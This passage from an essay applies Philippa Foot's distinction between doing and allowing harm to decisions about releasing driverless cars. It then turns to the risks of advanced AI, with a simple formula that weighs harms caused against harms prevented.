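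People also disagree about whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. She imagines a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release deadly fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. Most people think the hospital must not make the gas, even though five patients would die instead of one.

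A regulator could express this view by counting each harm that a machine causes as *w* times as bad as a harm it prevents, and allowing the machine only if:

*w* × harm caused < harm prevented

On roads where human drivers would kill 100 people, cars that are 10% safer would kill 90. These cars pass only if *w* is below 1.11, so the case for releasing them early fails if causing a death is more than about 11% worse than allowing one. Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes for every 100 in the human benchmark, so they pass with any *w* up to about 5.6. The survey in which people tolerated driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers implies a *w* of about 4 to 5.

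Kalra and Groves in effect set *w* at 1. The best argument for doing so is that a person killed by a drunk driver has lost as much as one killed by a software fault. The people whom an earlier release would have saved are also just as real, though they are easy to ignore because nobody can name them.

In Foot's example, the patient in the other room was safe until the hospital acted, while in most driverless-car cases the people on the roads are in danger whoever drives. If driverless cars lower the risk for every group of road users, each person has a better chance of survival with them than without them, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else's benefit. The objection is much stronger when deployment endangers people who were safe before, as when a city gains robotaxis on streets where few people used to drive.

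It also applies more to companies than to regulators. A company that doesn't deploy its safer car only fails to help, but a regulator that bans the car stops someone else from helping, which is closer to causing harm. A regulator therefore has less reason than a company to consider a ban blameless, and should count the people who would die because of it.

For advanced AI models, the distinction favors caution. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe are not in comparable danger today, so a developer that builds such a model puts them in the position of Foot's patient in the other room. The developer could reply that its model might cure diseases that kill millions of people, who also have a claim to help. But most of those cures would still be possible after a delay of a few years, whereas extinction would be permanent. How long to wait is still unclear, because people with fatal diseases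 would die in the meantime, and the benefit of waiting depends on whether researchers use the time to make the models safer.
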